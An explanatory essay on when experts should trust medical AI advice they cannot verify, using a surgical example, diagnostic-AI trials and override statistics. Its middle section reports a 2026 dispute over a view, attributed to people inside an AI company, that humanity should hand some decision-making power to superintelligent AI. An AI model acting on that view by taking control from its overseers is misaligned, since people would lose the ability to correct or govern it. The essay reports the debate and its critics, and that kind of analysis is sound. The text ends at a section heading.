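# Trusting AI recommendations that experts cannot verify: lessons from medicine, and who is responsible when the advice fails

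## The problem, and why medicine is the usual comparison

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can be right more often than the experts it advises and still give advice that looks wrong to them. Suppose a hospital uses such a system to help decide which patients need a certain operation. In similar past cases, the system was right 90% of the time, compared with 80% for the hospital's specialists judging on their own. The specialists would operate on a new patient, but the system advises against it. The specialists recheck the scans and blood tests and find nothing that would explain the advice.

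Either choice goes against something they have good reason to trust. If they cancel the operation, they set aside the judgement of specialists who have examined the patient, for reasons they cannot see. If they operate, they reject the advice of a system with half the specialists' error rate. Over the next hundred such patients, if they resemble past ones, a hospital that always followed its specialists would make about twenty wrong decisions, and one that always followed the system would make about ten. But these are averages, so they don't show whether the system is right about this woman.

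A system like this one is a statistically superior AI, meaning that it makes fewer errors on average than the relevant experts over a defined class of cases. It can still be wrong about any given patient. Specialists who follow its advice without checking its reasons show deference, which means accepting a verdict because of who or what gave it. If they operate against its advice, their decision is an override.

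### When experts cannot check the advice

The specialists are stuck because they have to act before they can find out who is right. A recommendation is unverifiable when the expert cannot establish, by reasoning or by tests, whether it is correct before having to act on it. Much surprising advice can be checked in time. For example, if a system marks a lump on a scan as cancer and the radiologist doubts it, a pathologist can examine a tissue sample under a microscope before anyone decides on treatment. If the system was wrong, the harm to the patient is limited to a needle biopsy and a few days of worry.

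Other advice can be judged only by its outcome. For example, the system might recommend sending a patient home when the doctors would rather keep him overnight. They find out whether the advice was right only after he has stayed well at home or come back in an ambulance, which is too late to help him. But a hospital that writes down every such case will in time have a record by which to judge the system.

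The operation example is harder because even the outcome may not show who was right. Doctors see what happens under the choice they made, but not what would have happened under the other one. If the specialists operate and the patient dies, she might have died without surgery too, perhaps sooner. If they operate and she recovers, she might have recovered anyway. If they follow the system and don't operate, and she dies, surgery might have saved her, or the disease might have killed her regardless. They learn much only if they don't operate and she stays well, which shows that she did not need the operation to survive.

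Researchers can compare groups. If they randomly assign similar patients to surgery or no surgery, the difference in death rates shows which choice is better on average, but not which was right for any individual patient. The 90 and the 80 in the example therefore need scrutiny, because someone had to decide what counted as the right answer in those past cases, and the right answer for an operation can't simply be looked up.

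Experts could check some other recommendations if they had more time. A repeat scan or a call to a specialist centre would settle the matter within days, but the patient is bleeding now. If the doctors can stabilise her and wait, they can check the recommendation. Waiting would not help in cases where the patient's outcome will never show who was right.

### Opacity is a different problem

People often blame this difficulty on AI being a "black box". The more exact term is opacity, which means that people cannot follow how a system got from its inputs to its output. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are very large collections of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs on many examples come out right. Nobody writes a rule such as "do not operate if the kidneys are failing". Each recommendation comes from running the patient's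 data through millions or billions of multiplications and additions. The developers can look at every weight and still be unable to name the fact about the patient that made the difference to the recommendation. A system that writes in plain language will give reasons when asked, but those reasons may not match the computation that produced the advice.

People can sometimes check an opaque system's advice. The clearest recent case is in mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, credited the discovery to "an alien mind that we don't understand" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*). But mathematicians don't need to understand Claude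 to check the proof, because a proof sets out its steps and they can test whether each one follows from those before it.

In the reverse case, people can follow a method but can't check its prediction in advance. A surgeon, for example, can estimate the risk of an operation with a table that assigns points for factors such as age and a weak heart. Anyone can add up the points on paper, but nobody can establish beforehand whether a particular patient will survive.

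Opacity still makes things worse because experts can't check the reasoning behind the advice and can only test it. In the operation example, no test would settle the matter in time. If the specialists could see that the system had advised against surgery because of a smudge on the scan, they could dismiss the advice in a minute.

### What to believe, what to do, and who answers for it

Suppose the system advises against an operation, and the specialists, having considered both records and this patient, put the chance that it is right at 60 per cent. To decide what to do, they must also weigh the harm of each possible mistake. A needless operation would mean six weeks of recovery, but the patient would die if she needed the operation and didn't get it. At these odds, operating is the better choice whenever missing a needed operation would be more than one and a half times as bad as performing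 a needless one. The specialists can therefore reasonably override the system here even though they think it is probably right. If a needless operation were the much graver mistake, they could reasonably follow the system's advice even if they thought it was probably wrong.

Suppose they operate on that reasoning and she dies in surgery. Even if the decision was sensible, the surgeon, the hospital that bought the system or the company that built it may have to answer for her death, or perhaps nobody will. The prospect of blame can also affect the decision, because a surgeon who expects more trouble for following a machine than for following custom has a motive to operate that has nothing to do with the patient.

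Medicine is the usual comparison for these questions, and a reasonable one. Its decisions recur, so a figure like "90 in 100" can be based on counted cases, whereas a government deciding whether to go to war has no hundred similar wars to count. Doctors and patients mostly agree on what a good result would be. Researchers have tested machines and doctors on the same cases, and the machines have sometimes scored better. Patients have always acted on medical advice they could not check, and courts have long had to decide when a doctor must pay for advice that did harm.

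Medicine also shows that AI does not necessarily replace experts when it outperforms them at a task. In February 2026, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and raised the argument that hospitals had kept hiring radiologists even though AI had been better at reading scans for a while. Amodei acknowledged that a patient might not want HAL, the computer in the film *2001*, to diagnose her cancer. He thought the value of a human touch would vary considerably by field.

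### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Later in that interview, Amodei said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to ...", meaning to AI. The remark drew public argument nine months later. The conversation, transcribed in Sozai's *Anthropic’s CEO*, was about courts, though the remark on its own reads like a general policy for hospitals. Douthat had suggested that a future version of Claude might be able to replace a judge, and that only law and custom would keep a human on the bench. Amodei answered that in many cases people do want to stay in charge, even in some where humans on average decide worse. He then gave life-critical cases as an exception, and immediately added that society can adapt only so fast.

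In the passage, Amodei therefore mostly argues for keeping people in charge, but makes an exception for cases like the one in the operation example. He did not explain what handing over such a case would involve. A hospital could let the system advise a surgeon or let it overrule one, and the difference is crucial for the specialists in the example.

The remark resurfaced on 25 November 2026, when Mills (2026), in the Axios article *Scoop*, described a view common inside Anthropic that humanity should hand some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Proponents argue that if AI has proved better than people at curing illness or averting disasters, keeping people in charge is unreasonable and perhaps wrong. They make the same argument about self-driving cars, saying that when statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive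 far less, if at all.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how widely Anthropic's staff hold this view, because the account relies on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. A spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Speaking on the record, Dean Ball of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, called the view "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, and added that not everyone who holds it welcomes the prospect.

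Wang had already attacked the idea of a "handover" of society to AI in a post on 22 November, without naming Anthropic. In *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, Giella (2026) quoted him as finding it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraint, or of AI a thousand times more capable than they are in every field. He also objected to the fatalism of colleagues who treat such systems as inevitable and ask only how to build them safely. He wrote that technology should leave all humans with greater agency.

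Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that offering people a cure for cancer is "a terrible sales pitch" if they must lose "all agency and control and voice in the future" in exchange, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). On 18 November, he argued that control could pass to AI by accident as well as by design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

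Amodei answered Axios within hours, writing that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished AI governing society, which he opposes, from AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quoted him as calling his view of such tasks mixed, though he said greater autonomy for AI was "clearly desirable in many cases" and would save many lives. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that he compared the question of AI governing society with old arguments about autocracy. Even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, he argued, that would not justify giving up self-determination. The Straits Times pointed out that he did not address his earlier remarks.

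He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while building the same kinds of products, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him on this (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). The journalist Garrison Lovely made a different complaint in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026). He argued that a legitimate democratic process would begin by asking the public whether to build such AI at all, a decision that Amodei had in effect already made for everyone else.

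The two camps may disagree less about the operation example than they seem to. Wang and Altman object to handing over society, and so does Amodei. Cancelling one operation on a machine's advice is a task by Amodei's definition, and nothing Wang or Altman said in these exchanges would forbid it. The comparison with cars also gives the specialists little help. A city that compares driverless cars with human drivers is choosing in advance who should drive, so it can rely on averages. The specialists have already examined the patient and disagree with the system about her. Their view may reflect information that the system lacks, or it may be one of the twenty in a hundred that they get wrong.

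Amodei's distinction between tasks and government is also less clear in a hospital than it seems. Deciding whether one patient needs a transplant is a task, but deciding which of forty patients gets the only liver is both a task and a small act of government, because people disagree about what would be fair and no record of past outcomes can settle the disagreement. A health service could end up leaving such decisions to AI without anyone voting for it, by following good advice one case at a time. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears something similar on a larger scale. In comments that Castro quoted, he described a future in which people no longer understand the finance, politics or science on which their lives depend.

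## What it means for an AI to be better than doctors

The operation example gives the system a score of 90 and the specialists a score of 80 without explaining what the scores measure. People who call an AI better than doctors may mean that it diagnosed more written test cases correctly, read stored scans or records more accurately, did better with patients in a working clinic, or made patients healthier. A system can succeed at one of these and fail at another. AI now beats generalist doctors by a wide margin on written cases, but the two large trials described below followed patients afterwards and found no significant improvement in their health.

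### Written cases

The widest gap between AI and doctors comes from a test at Microsoft. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 cases into question-and-answer exercises. The cases came from a *New England Journal of Medicine* series in which doctors work through a puzzling illness before learning the answer. The doctor or AI being tested starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks for more history or orders tests. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. If the real doctors never ran a requested test, the model makes up a plausible result. Another language model compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

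Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of five doctors, one of whom argues against the leading diagnosis while another objects to expensive tests. At its most accurate setting, it diagnosed 85.5% of the cases correctly. Twenty-one practising doctors averaged 19.9%, and the best reached 41%. The underlying model, OpenAI's o3, scored 78.6% without the panel, so the panel added fairly little.

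The doctors worked under conditions that no hospital would impose. All were generalists, seventeen in primary care and four in hospitals, who might well refer patients like these to specialists. The researchers also barred them from using search engines or other outside sources, because the answers are online. The 19.9% therefore measures how well generalists do alone and from memory on cases that the journal chose for their difficulty. Because none of the 304 patients was healthy, the researchers could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in a healthy person.

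*Science* published the study on 22 October 2026. The system's score was then 83%, according to Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026). The 2025 version of the study reported that the system was four times as accurate as general physicians, but Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reported "more than twice" their accuracy.

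A system that excels at rare puzzles might still do badly with ordinary complaints. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in Polish on 150 invented primary-care patients. Eight doctors, three of them still in training, matched the intended diagnosis in 57% of cases. Moonshot's Kimi K3 matched it in 78.7%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 74%, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in 70.7% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 66.7%. Doctorina, a medical product built on language models, scored highest, at 82%. Most of the researchers work for a company that sells medical AI, so the results for the four general models, in which the company had less of a stake, are more persuasive. Physician reviewers rated 26% of the doctors' treatment plans poor or very poor, compared with 5% of Opus 5's.

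### Stored records and scans

Real patient records are messier than test cases, whose writers have already decided which facts matter. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) used the records of 76 randomly selected patients from a Boston hospital's emergency department. They gave the text to o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, and to two senior physicians, and asked each for a list of likely diagnoses at three points in the patient's stay.

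The AI's lead was largest at the start, when a nurse has just assessed the patient and little is known. At that point, o1 named the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, for 51 of the 76 patients, while the two physicians did so for 42 and 38. By the time of admission to a ward, the AI had done so for 62 patients and the better physician for 60. Two other physicians scored the lists of diagnoses and could almost never tell which ones came from a machine. But they gave the same score only 54% of the time, so their scores are a fairly rough measure.

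The earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), reported "superhuman" abilities. The version published in *Science* drops that word from its title and abstract and stresses that the comparison covered only text. Doctors also look at the patient and hear how distressed she sounds. Emergency doctors often need to decide who can wait and who can go home before they need the exact diagnosis.

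AI has outperformed experts at reading some kinds of medical images for years. In 2020, Google's system beat experts at reading stored mammograms, missing fewer cancers and raising fewer false alarms. In a 2025 multicentre study by Frederik Christiansen and others, neural networks outperformed both expert and non-expert examiners at detecting ovarian cancer on ultrasound. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) cites both results as reasons why courts may soon have to ask whether a doctor should have deferred to a machine. Neither result shows what happens when a system is used in a clinic, where the equipment may differ and someone has to act on the output.

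### Patients in a working clinic

Google has tried its diagnostic chatbot, AMIE, on real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 people described their symptoms to it by text in the days before an urgent-care appointment in Boston. A physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one. Eight weeks later, the researchers looked up each patient's final diagnosis and found that AMIE had listed it in 90% of cases. Reviewers who did not know which diagnoses were AMIE's rated them about as good as those of the clinicians who saw the patients, but they found the clinicians' treatment plans more practical and cost-effective.

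This is weaker evidence of equality than it looks, because the clinicians received AMIE's conversation with the patient, including its list of possible diagnoses, before their own appointment. But only the clinicians could examine the patient. The clinic also excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints.

Breast screening has much stronger evidence. In Sweden, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. The AI system sorted mammograms into those that needed one reader and those that needed two, and helped radiologists spot suspicious areas. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers that came to light by the end of follow-up, against 73.8% without it,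 with the same rate of false alarms. It also reduced radiologists' reading by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

A radiologist still read every mammogram in the trial, so the result favours radiologists with AI over radiologists without it. A hospital could not use it to justify letting the AI overrule a radiologist.

### Patients' health

Finding more cancer does not necessarily make women healthier. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and removing them means unnecessary surgery. The Swedish researchers therefore chose as their main measure interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. Screening that catches more of the dangerous tumours should leave fewer interval cancers.

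There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. That is about one woman fewer in every 5,000, and chance could easily account for it. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was appreciably worse, and found that it was not. But the published rates imply that screening with AI found roughly 75 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only about 11. Some of the other 64 or so may be tumours that would have surfaced in later years, and finding those early would be a real gain. Others may have been harmless. Longer follow-up would help to separate the two, and deaths from breast cancer would be an even better measure.

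The most direct test of AI advice on patients' health comes from Kenya. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial that enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi in 2025. The clinicians were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often work without a doctor to consult. The researchers randomly gave 52 of them a tool that checked their notes and warned of likely mistakes, while 51 worked without it.

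Experts who reviewed a sample of the notes judged that officers with AI more often recorded appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. In an earlier study of essentially the same tool, covering 39,849 visits, clinicians with access to it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to the summary in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025). Yet in the later trial, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had AI and 2.0% of those whose officer did not. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the data were compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher.

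Better decisions on paper may have changed little because most of these patients would have recovered anyway. About 98 in 100 did well in both groups, which left little room for improvement and made any benefit hard to detect. The tool also ran on GPT-4o (Michigan Public, 2026), which was already well behind the best models when the results came out in June 2026. A current model might do better, but it would also have few bad outcomes to prevent.

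### How an average can hide harm

In the Kenyan study, patients did slightly worse with AI by the raw count, but the estimates for individual clinics favoured AI in 14 of the 16. This kind of reversal, called Simpson's paradox, can arise when the two groups are spread unevenly across clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, officers with AI saw 329 of the 353 patients in the analysis, while at the Pipeline clinic, officers without it saw 585 of 675. If treatment failed more often at clinics like Kawangware, whatever the officers did, the raw count would make AI look worse than it was.

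An average can also make a system look better than it is for some patients. Suppose that the hospital in the operation example had tested its system on 1,000 past patients, of whom 100 had kidney failure:

| Patients | Number | System right | Specialists right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without kidney failure | 900 | 846 (94%) | 720 (80%) |
| With kidney failure | 100 | 54 (54%) | 80 (80%) |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 800 (80%) |

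The system is right in 90% of cases overall, as advertised. But if the hospital followed it for every patient with kidney failure, the hospital would make 46 wrong decisions per hundred instead of 20. This could easily happen if few of the patients in the training data had kidney failure, since the system could score well without learning much about them. Berz warns that overall gains can hide systematic harm to minority groups.

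Small groups are also the hardest to check. If the hospital had tested only 20 patients with kidney failure, the system might have got 11 right and the specialists 16. The system's true accuracy could then plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters, and the test would not firmly establish a difference between the system and the specialists. So when a maker reports no significant difference between groups, the buyer should ask how many patients were in the smallest one. The Swedish trial was large enough to give useful evidence about different groups. The gain in cancers caught appeared across age groups and in both dense and less dense breasts, but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread beyond where they began.

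Averages also hide how serious the mistakes are. A system that makes half as many errors as a doctor can do more harm if its errors are deadlier. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested 20 language models and 4 medical AI tools on requests for specialist advice. Following the recommendations directly could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. A doctor who reads a sensible-looking plan may not notice what is missing. In one written exercise by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, o1 explained its reasoning far better than the physicians did but was not significantly better at listing the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss.

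### Who decides what the right answer was

Researchers score doctors and AIs against an answer key, called the reference standard. This is often the opinion of experts, in which case the test cannot show that an AI is more accurate than those experts.

Suppose three eminent radiologists examine 1,000 scans, and researchers treat their joint verdict as the truth. The panel finds 50 cancers and misses 10 that are too faint for humans to see. One AI system finds all 60, but the researchers count the other 10 as false alarms. A second system finds only the panel's 50 and gets a perfect score. The researchers therefore rank the worse system first, and nobody will discover the mistake until the other 10 patients fall ill.

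When a panel of experts marks the test, an AI can beat ordinary doctors by agreeing with the panel more often than they do, but it can't beat the panel itself. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 language models with 60 practitioners, using cases from real outpatients. Five senior experts in the tradition marked the answers, and the best models scored higher than the practitioners. This is good evidence that the models write what senior experts approve of, but the marks don't measure whether the patients would have got better.

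Written guidelines have a weakness similar to a panel's, although they seem more objective. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) draws 3,200 test scenarios from *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for doctors that relies on expert opinion where evidence is scarce. It adds 731 on points where the reference work's American and international editions differ, and 630 on advice that the editors had recently updated. The right answer on those points can vary by country or change within months. A system that worked out the new advice before the editors adopted it would have been marked wrong.

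Scoring AI advice against guidelines can also miss harmful recommendations. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports on AI support in 16 Kenyan clinics. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, yet reviewers judged a recommendation actively harmful in 7.8% of visits. Follow-up found that no patient had come to harm as a result.

Sometimes the scores give reason to suspect that the answer key is wrong. In the Polish study, all five AI systems missed the intended diagnosis in eight cases, and in seven of those, every doctor who saw the case missed it too. These cases may have been the hardest of the 150, or the people who wrote them may have had the wrong diagnosis in mind. Because the patients were invented, nobody can check the diagnoses by following up with them.

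To show that a system is more accurate than the best experts, researchers therefore need evidence that arrives later and doesn't depend on the experts' reading. Examples are a pathologist's report on a tissue sample and a cancer that appears eighteen months after a clear scan. Even this evidence is incomplete. Surgeons take samples only where somebody suspected cancer, so tissue reports alone don't reveal the cancers that everyone missed, and the Swedish researchers also had to count cancers that appeared after screening.

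Even later facts may not settle who was right about an operation. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) notes the same difficulty with second opinions, since it is not always possible to establish which doctor was more accurate. So the system's 90% in the operation example probably came from a panel of surgeons who reviewed old files. If so, it means the system agreed with senior surgeons nine times out of ten, which is an awkward reason to follow it when the surgeons are sure it is wrong.

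### What to ask before calling a system superior

A hospital that wants to buy such a system should first ask which doctors it beat. In the Polish study, Doctorina's lead over individual doctors ranged from about 7 to 47 percentage points. A hospital with strong specialists may gain little from a system that would greatly help a rural clinic. The hospital should also ask whether the doctors in the comparison could look things up, call a colleague and examine the patient, as its own doctors can.

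The version of the model matters too. By the time researchers have finished a trial with thousands of patients, the model they tested is usually out of date. The buyer may have to choose between an old model tested in such a trial and a newer, untested one that does better on written cases. The right choice depends on the decision. Where mistakes do little harm and doctors can catch them, the newer model is probably the better choice. For a decision like the one about surgery, the hospital has good reason to want the trial. Even the same version can give different answers to the same case. When Nkansah and colleagues ran Doctorina twice on the same 150 patients, it was right in one run and wrong in the other for 22 of them. A clinician who gets surprising advice can at least run the case again.

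Berz points out that doctors can prescribe a drug without knowing the details of its trials because it had to meet clear standards of safety and effectiveness, whereas the official safety marks on medical AI give no comparable assurance. She adds that clinicians can rarely judge whether the training data resemble their own patients. A hospital can partly make up for this by running the system on its own patients for some months without showing anyone the advice, and comparing the advice with the patients' outcomes. It should decide beforehand which groups of patients to count separately, and continue until even the small groups include enough patients to give meaningful results.

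The specialists in the operation example need a more specific figure than the brochure's: how often the system has been right about patients like this one, compared with surgeons like themselves. They also need to know who decided what was right. If the patient has kidney failure and the hospital's records show the same pattern as the table above, the system is less reliable than they are in her case, and they should give its advice less weight than their own judgment.

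## What a disagreement between the expert and the AI shows

Suppose the patient in the operation example has no kidney failure, the figures of 90% and 80% hold for patients like her, and the specialists still think the system has made a mistake. Their objection is evidence against the advice because they are right 80% of the time, and a short calculation shows how much it should count.

### The weight of an objection

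With only two options, to operate or not, exactly one side is right whenever the specialists and the system disagree. Assume for now that their errors are independent, meaning that the specialists do equally well whether the system is right or wrong. A hundred patients then divide up as follows:

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists right | 72 | 8 |
| Specialists wrong | 18 | 2 |

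The specialists and the system disagree about 26 patients, and the system is right about 18 of them, or 69%. The specialists' objection therefore lowers the chance that the system is right from 90% to 69%. This large drop is a reason to doubt the view of some philosophers that people should stop counting their own opinion once they recognise a better judge. But the system is still more likely to be right than the specialists.

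The specialists' objection is useful evidence that the advice is wrong because they object to 80% of the system's wrong advice and only 20% of its right advice. If they objected to nearly everything, an objection would mean little. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a review which found that doctors override between 46% and 96% of computerized medication alerts. It argues that these overrides provide valuable information about patients and that hospitals are wrong to treat them as failures. That is plausible where doctors override after some thought, but in a hospital where they dismiss 96% of alerts, one more dismissal is weak evidence that the alert was wrong.

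A study of ear disease is similar to the operation example. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) compared three professors of otology with an AI system on the same 100 images of eardrums. The professors identified the main condition correctly in 78.7% of their readings, and the AI did so for 95% of the images. The professors' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 76 of 300 readings. The published totals imply that the AI was right in 61 or 62 of those 76, or about 81%, which is close to the share expected if the professors and the AI made their errors independently.

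The test favoured the AI, however. The two ear specialists who supplied the correct answers had also labelled the AI's training images. The professors saw only a still image, whereas in a clinic they could have examined the patient.

### Shared mistakes

Errors are often not independent, because a blurred scan can mislead both the specialist and the system. Suppose both are wrong about the same 6 patients in 100 instead of 2, while their overall scores stay the same. The system alone is then wrong about 4 patients, and the specialists alone about 14. They disagree about these 18 patients, and the system is right about 14 of them, or 78%.

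So the more mistakes the two sides share, the less the specialists' objection should count. If the specialists shared all ten of the system's mistakes, the system would be right in every disagreement. If they shared none, it would be right in 20 disagreements out of 30. With scores of 90 and 80, then, the system must be right in at least two-thirds of disagreements. Shared mistakes also make agreement less reassuring. When both sides are wrong about 6 patients, 7% of the verdicts they agree on are wrong, compared with 3% when both are wrong about 2.

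*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analysed seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. In all seven studies, by the paper's counts, the clinician and the AI were both wrong on the same case more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. These shared errors were only slightly more common than expected for spinal X-rays, but 2.4 times as common as expected for images of the small bowel. In the four studies where the AI was more accurate overall, it led by 3 to 11 percentage points and was right in 56% to 68% of disagreements.

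AI systems can also make the same mistakes as each other, so a second AI that agrees with the first may add little evidence that the first is right. *CheXthought* (2026) compared three AI models with human readers of chest X-rays. Overall, the models disagreed with humans about as often as humans disagreed with each other, in roughly 32% of readings. On whether a lung had collapsed, however, the models disagreed with humans 34% of the time and with each other only 21% of the time.

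### When either side is unusually sure

Suppose the specialists are certain that the patient needs surgery, and the hospital's records show that they are right 95% of the time when they are this certain. If the system is still right 90% of the time and its errors are independent of theirs, then in 100 such cases the specialists would be right and the system wrong about 9.5 times, and the reverse would happen about 4.5 times. The system's chance of being right in a disagreement therefore falls to 32%.

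If the system also reports high confidence, and is right 99% of the time when it does, its chance of being right in a disagreement rises to 84%, even against specialists who are certain. The side that makes fewer errors in cases of this kind is more likely to be right, and a side's overall error rate matters only if nobody has a more specific figure.

Both confidence figures need to be based on past results, because a surgeon can feel certain and be right only 80% of the time. The 32% may also be too low, because specialists tend to be certain about easy cases, and the system is probably right more than 90% of the time on those. The hospital would learn more by counting how often each side was right in past cases where a specialist felt certain and disagreed with the system.

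### The direction of the disagreement

The 69% figure combines cases in which the system advises surgery and the specialists advise against it with cases in which the reverse is true. The system's chance of being right can differ greatly between the two. Suppose that 80 of every 100 patients who reach these specialists need the operation, and that the system and the specialists are each as accurate with patients who need it as with patients who don't. The system is then right 90% of the time when it alone advises surgery, but only 36% of the time when it alone advises against surgery, as in the operation example, because most patients need the operation.

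Doctors and AI also disagree more often in one direction than in the other. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) found that radiologists checking scans for blood clots in the lungs rejected 15.9% of the AI's positive findings but only 2.8% of its negative ones. A hospital should therefore record disagreements over positive and negative findings separately. It should also check that the AI outperforms its doctors both at finding patients who need treatment and at ruling out those who don't. Campagner and colleagues call this stricter requirement Meehl's postulate, after the psychologist Paul Meehl.

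### What each mistake would cost

At 69%, a hospital that always followed the system in disagreements like this one would spare 18 patients a needless operation for every 8 to whom it denied a necessary one. That pays unless wrongly following the advice costs more than 2.25 times what rightly following it gains, since 18 divided by 8 is 2.25. The break-even point moves with the probability:

| Assumption | Chance that the system is right | Following pays if a wrongly withheld operation costs less than |
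|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 69% | 2.25 times the gain |
| Both sides wrong about 6 patients in 100 | 78% | 3.5 times |
| Specialists certain, and right 95% of the time | 32% | 0.47 times |
| The same, with the system's confidence right 99% of the time | 84% | 5.2 times |
| 80 in 100 patients need surgery, and the system advises against it | 36% | 0.56 times |

None of these figures is high enough to justify following advice against a life-saving operation. Suppose surgery kills 2 in 100 patients, and everyone who needs it but goes without dies. Withholding surgery from 100 patients who need it then causes 98 more deaths than operating, while operating on 100 who don't need it causes 2. Counting only deaths, the specialists should operate unless the chance that the system is right is above 98%. If going without surgery meant only a few more weeks of pain and a later operation, 69%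 could easily be enough.

The specialists also need to know whether the system's advice already accounts for the harm of a wrong decision. If the system only estimates whether the patient needs surgery, they must weigh that harm themselves. But if its developers have already built in the harm of missing a needed operation, specialists who weigh it again will count it twice.

### A fact the system lacks

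In 1954, Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones. The statistical method did as well or better in every study, although the clinicians in several of them had extra information. But Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema this week because he nearly always does, anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction.

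The specialists might have a broken-leg case of their own. Perhaps the system used this morning's scan and blood tests, but the patient's abdomen has become rigid in the past hour, which can mean that her bowel has burst. If the system's advice alone puts the odds at nine to one that she can do without surgery, a new fact outweighs that advice only if it is more than nine times as common among patients who need the operation as among those who don't. A rigid abdomen might well meet that threshold, but a general impression that she looks unwell probably would not. If the system had the fact, the specialists have less reason to override the advice, which may already reflect it.

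People often think a case is an exception that the algorithm has missed when it isn't. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who can override an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

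Judges who beat the algorithm may be better at picking out the facts that matter. A review, *Man and machine* (2026), describes an analysis in which researchers gave a statistical model extra details from case reports, such as whether the defendant was homeless. The details improved the model's predictions of these judges' decisions but worsened its predictions for the other judges. The sample included only 62 judges, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

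Experts can also catch real faults when they override an AI. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a child-protection hotline where a glitch caused a risk-scoring tool to show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong.

In medicine, how often clinicians are right to overrule an AI depends on which of them is more accurate. In the four studies from Campagner and colleagues where the AI was more accurate on average, clinicians who kept their own diagnosis when the AI disagreed were right 39% to 49% of the time. In the other three, they were right 59% to 83% of the time. Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, whose mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than a real system's. Clinicians who overruled the AI were right most often in the two studies with real systems, but in both, clinicians were already slightly more accurate than the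 AI.

The ear study suggests that an expert's disagreement with the AI deserves more weight if the expert still disagrees after a second look. The professors' first diagnosis was right in only about one in six of their disagreements with the AI. Three months later, they read the images again, this time with the AI's answers, and again rejected 26 of the answers they had first disagreed with. They were right in 11 of those 26 cases, or 42%. They would still have done better to accept the AI's answer every time.

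### Cases unlike those in the test

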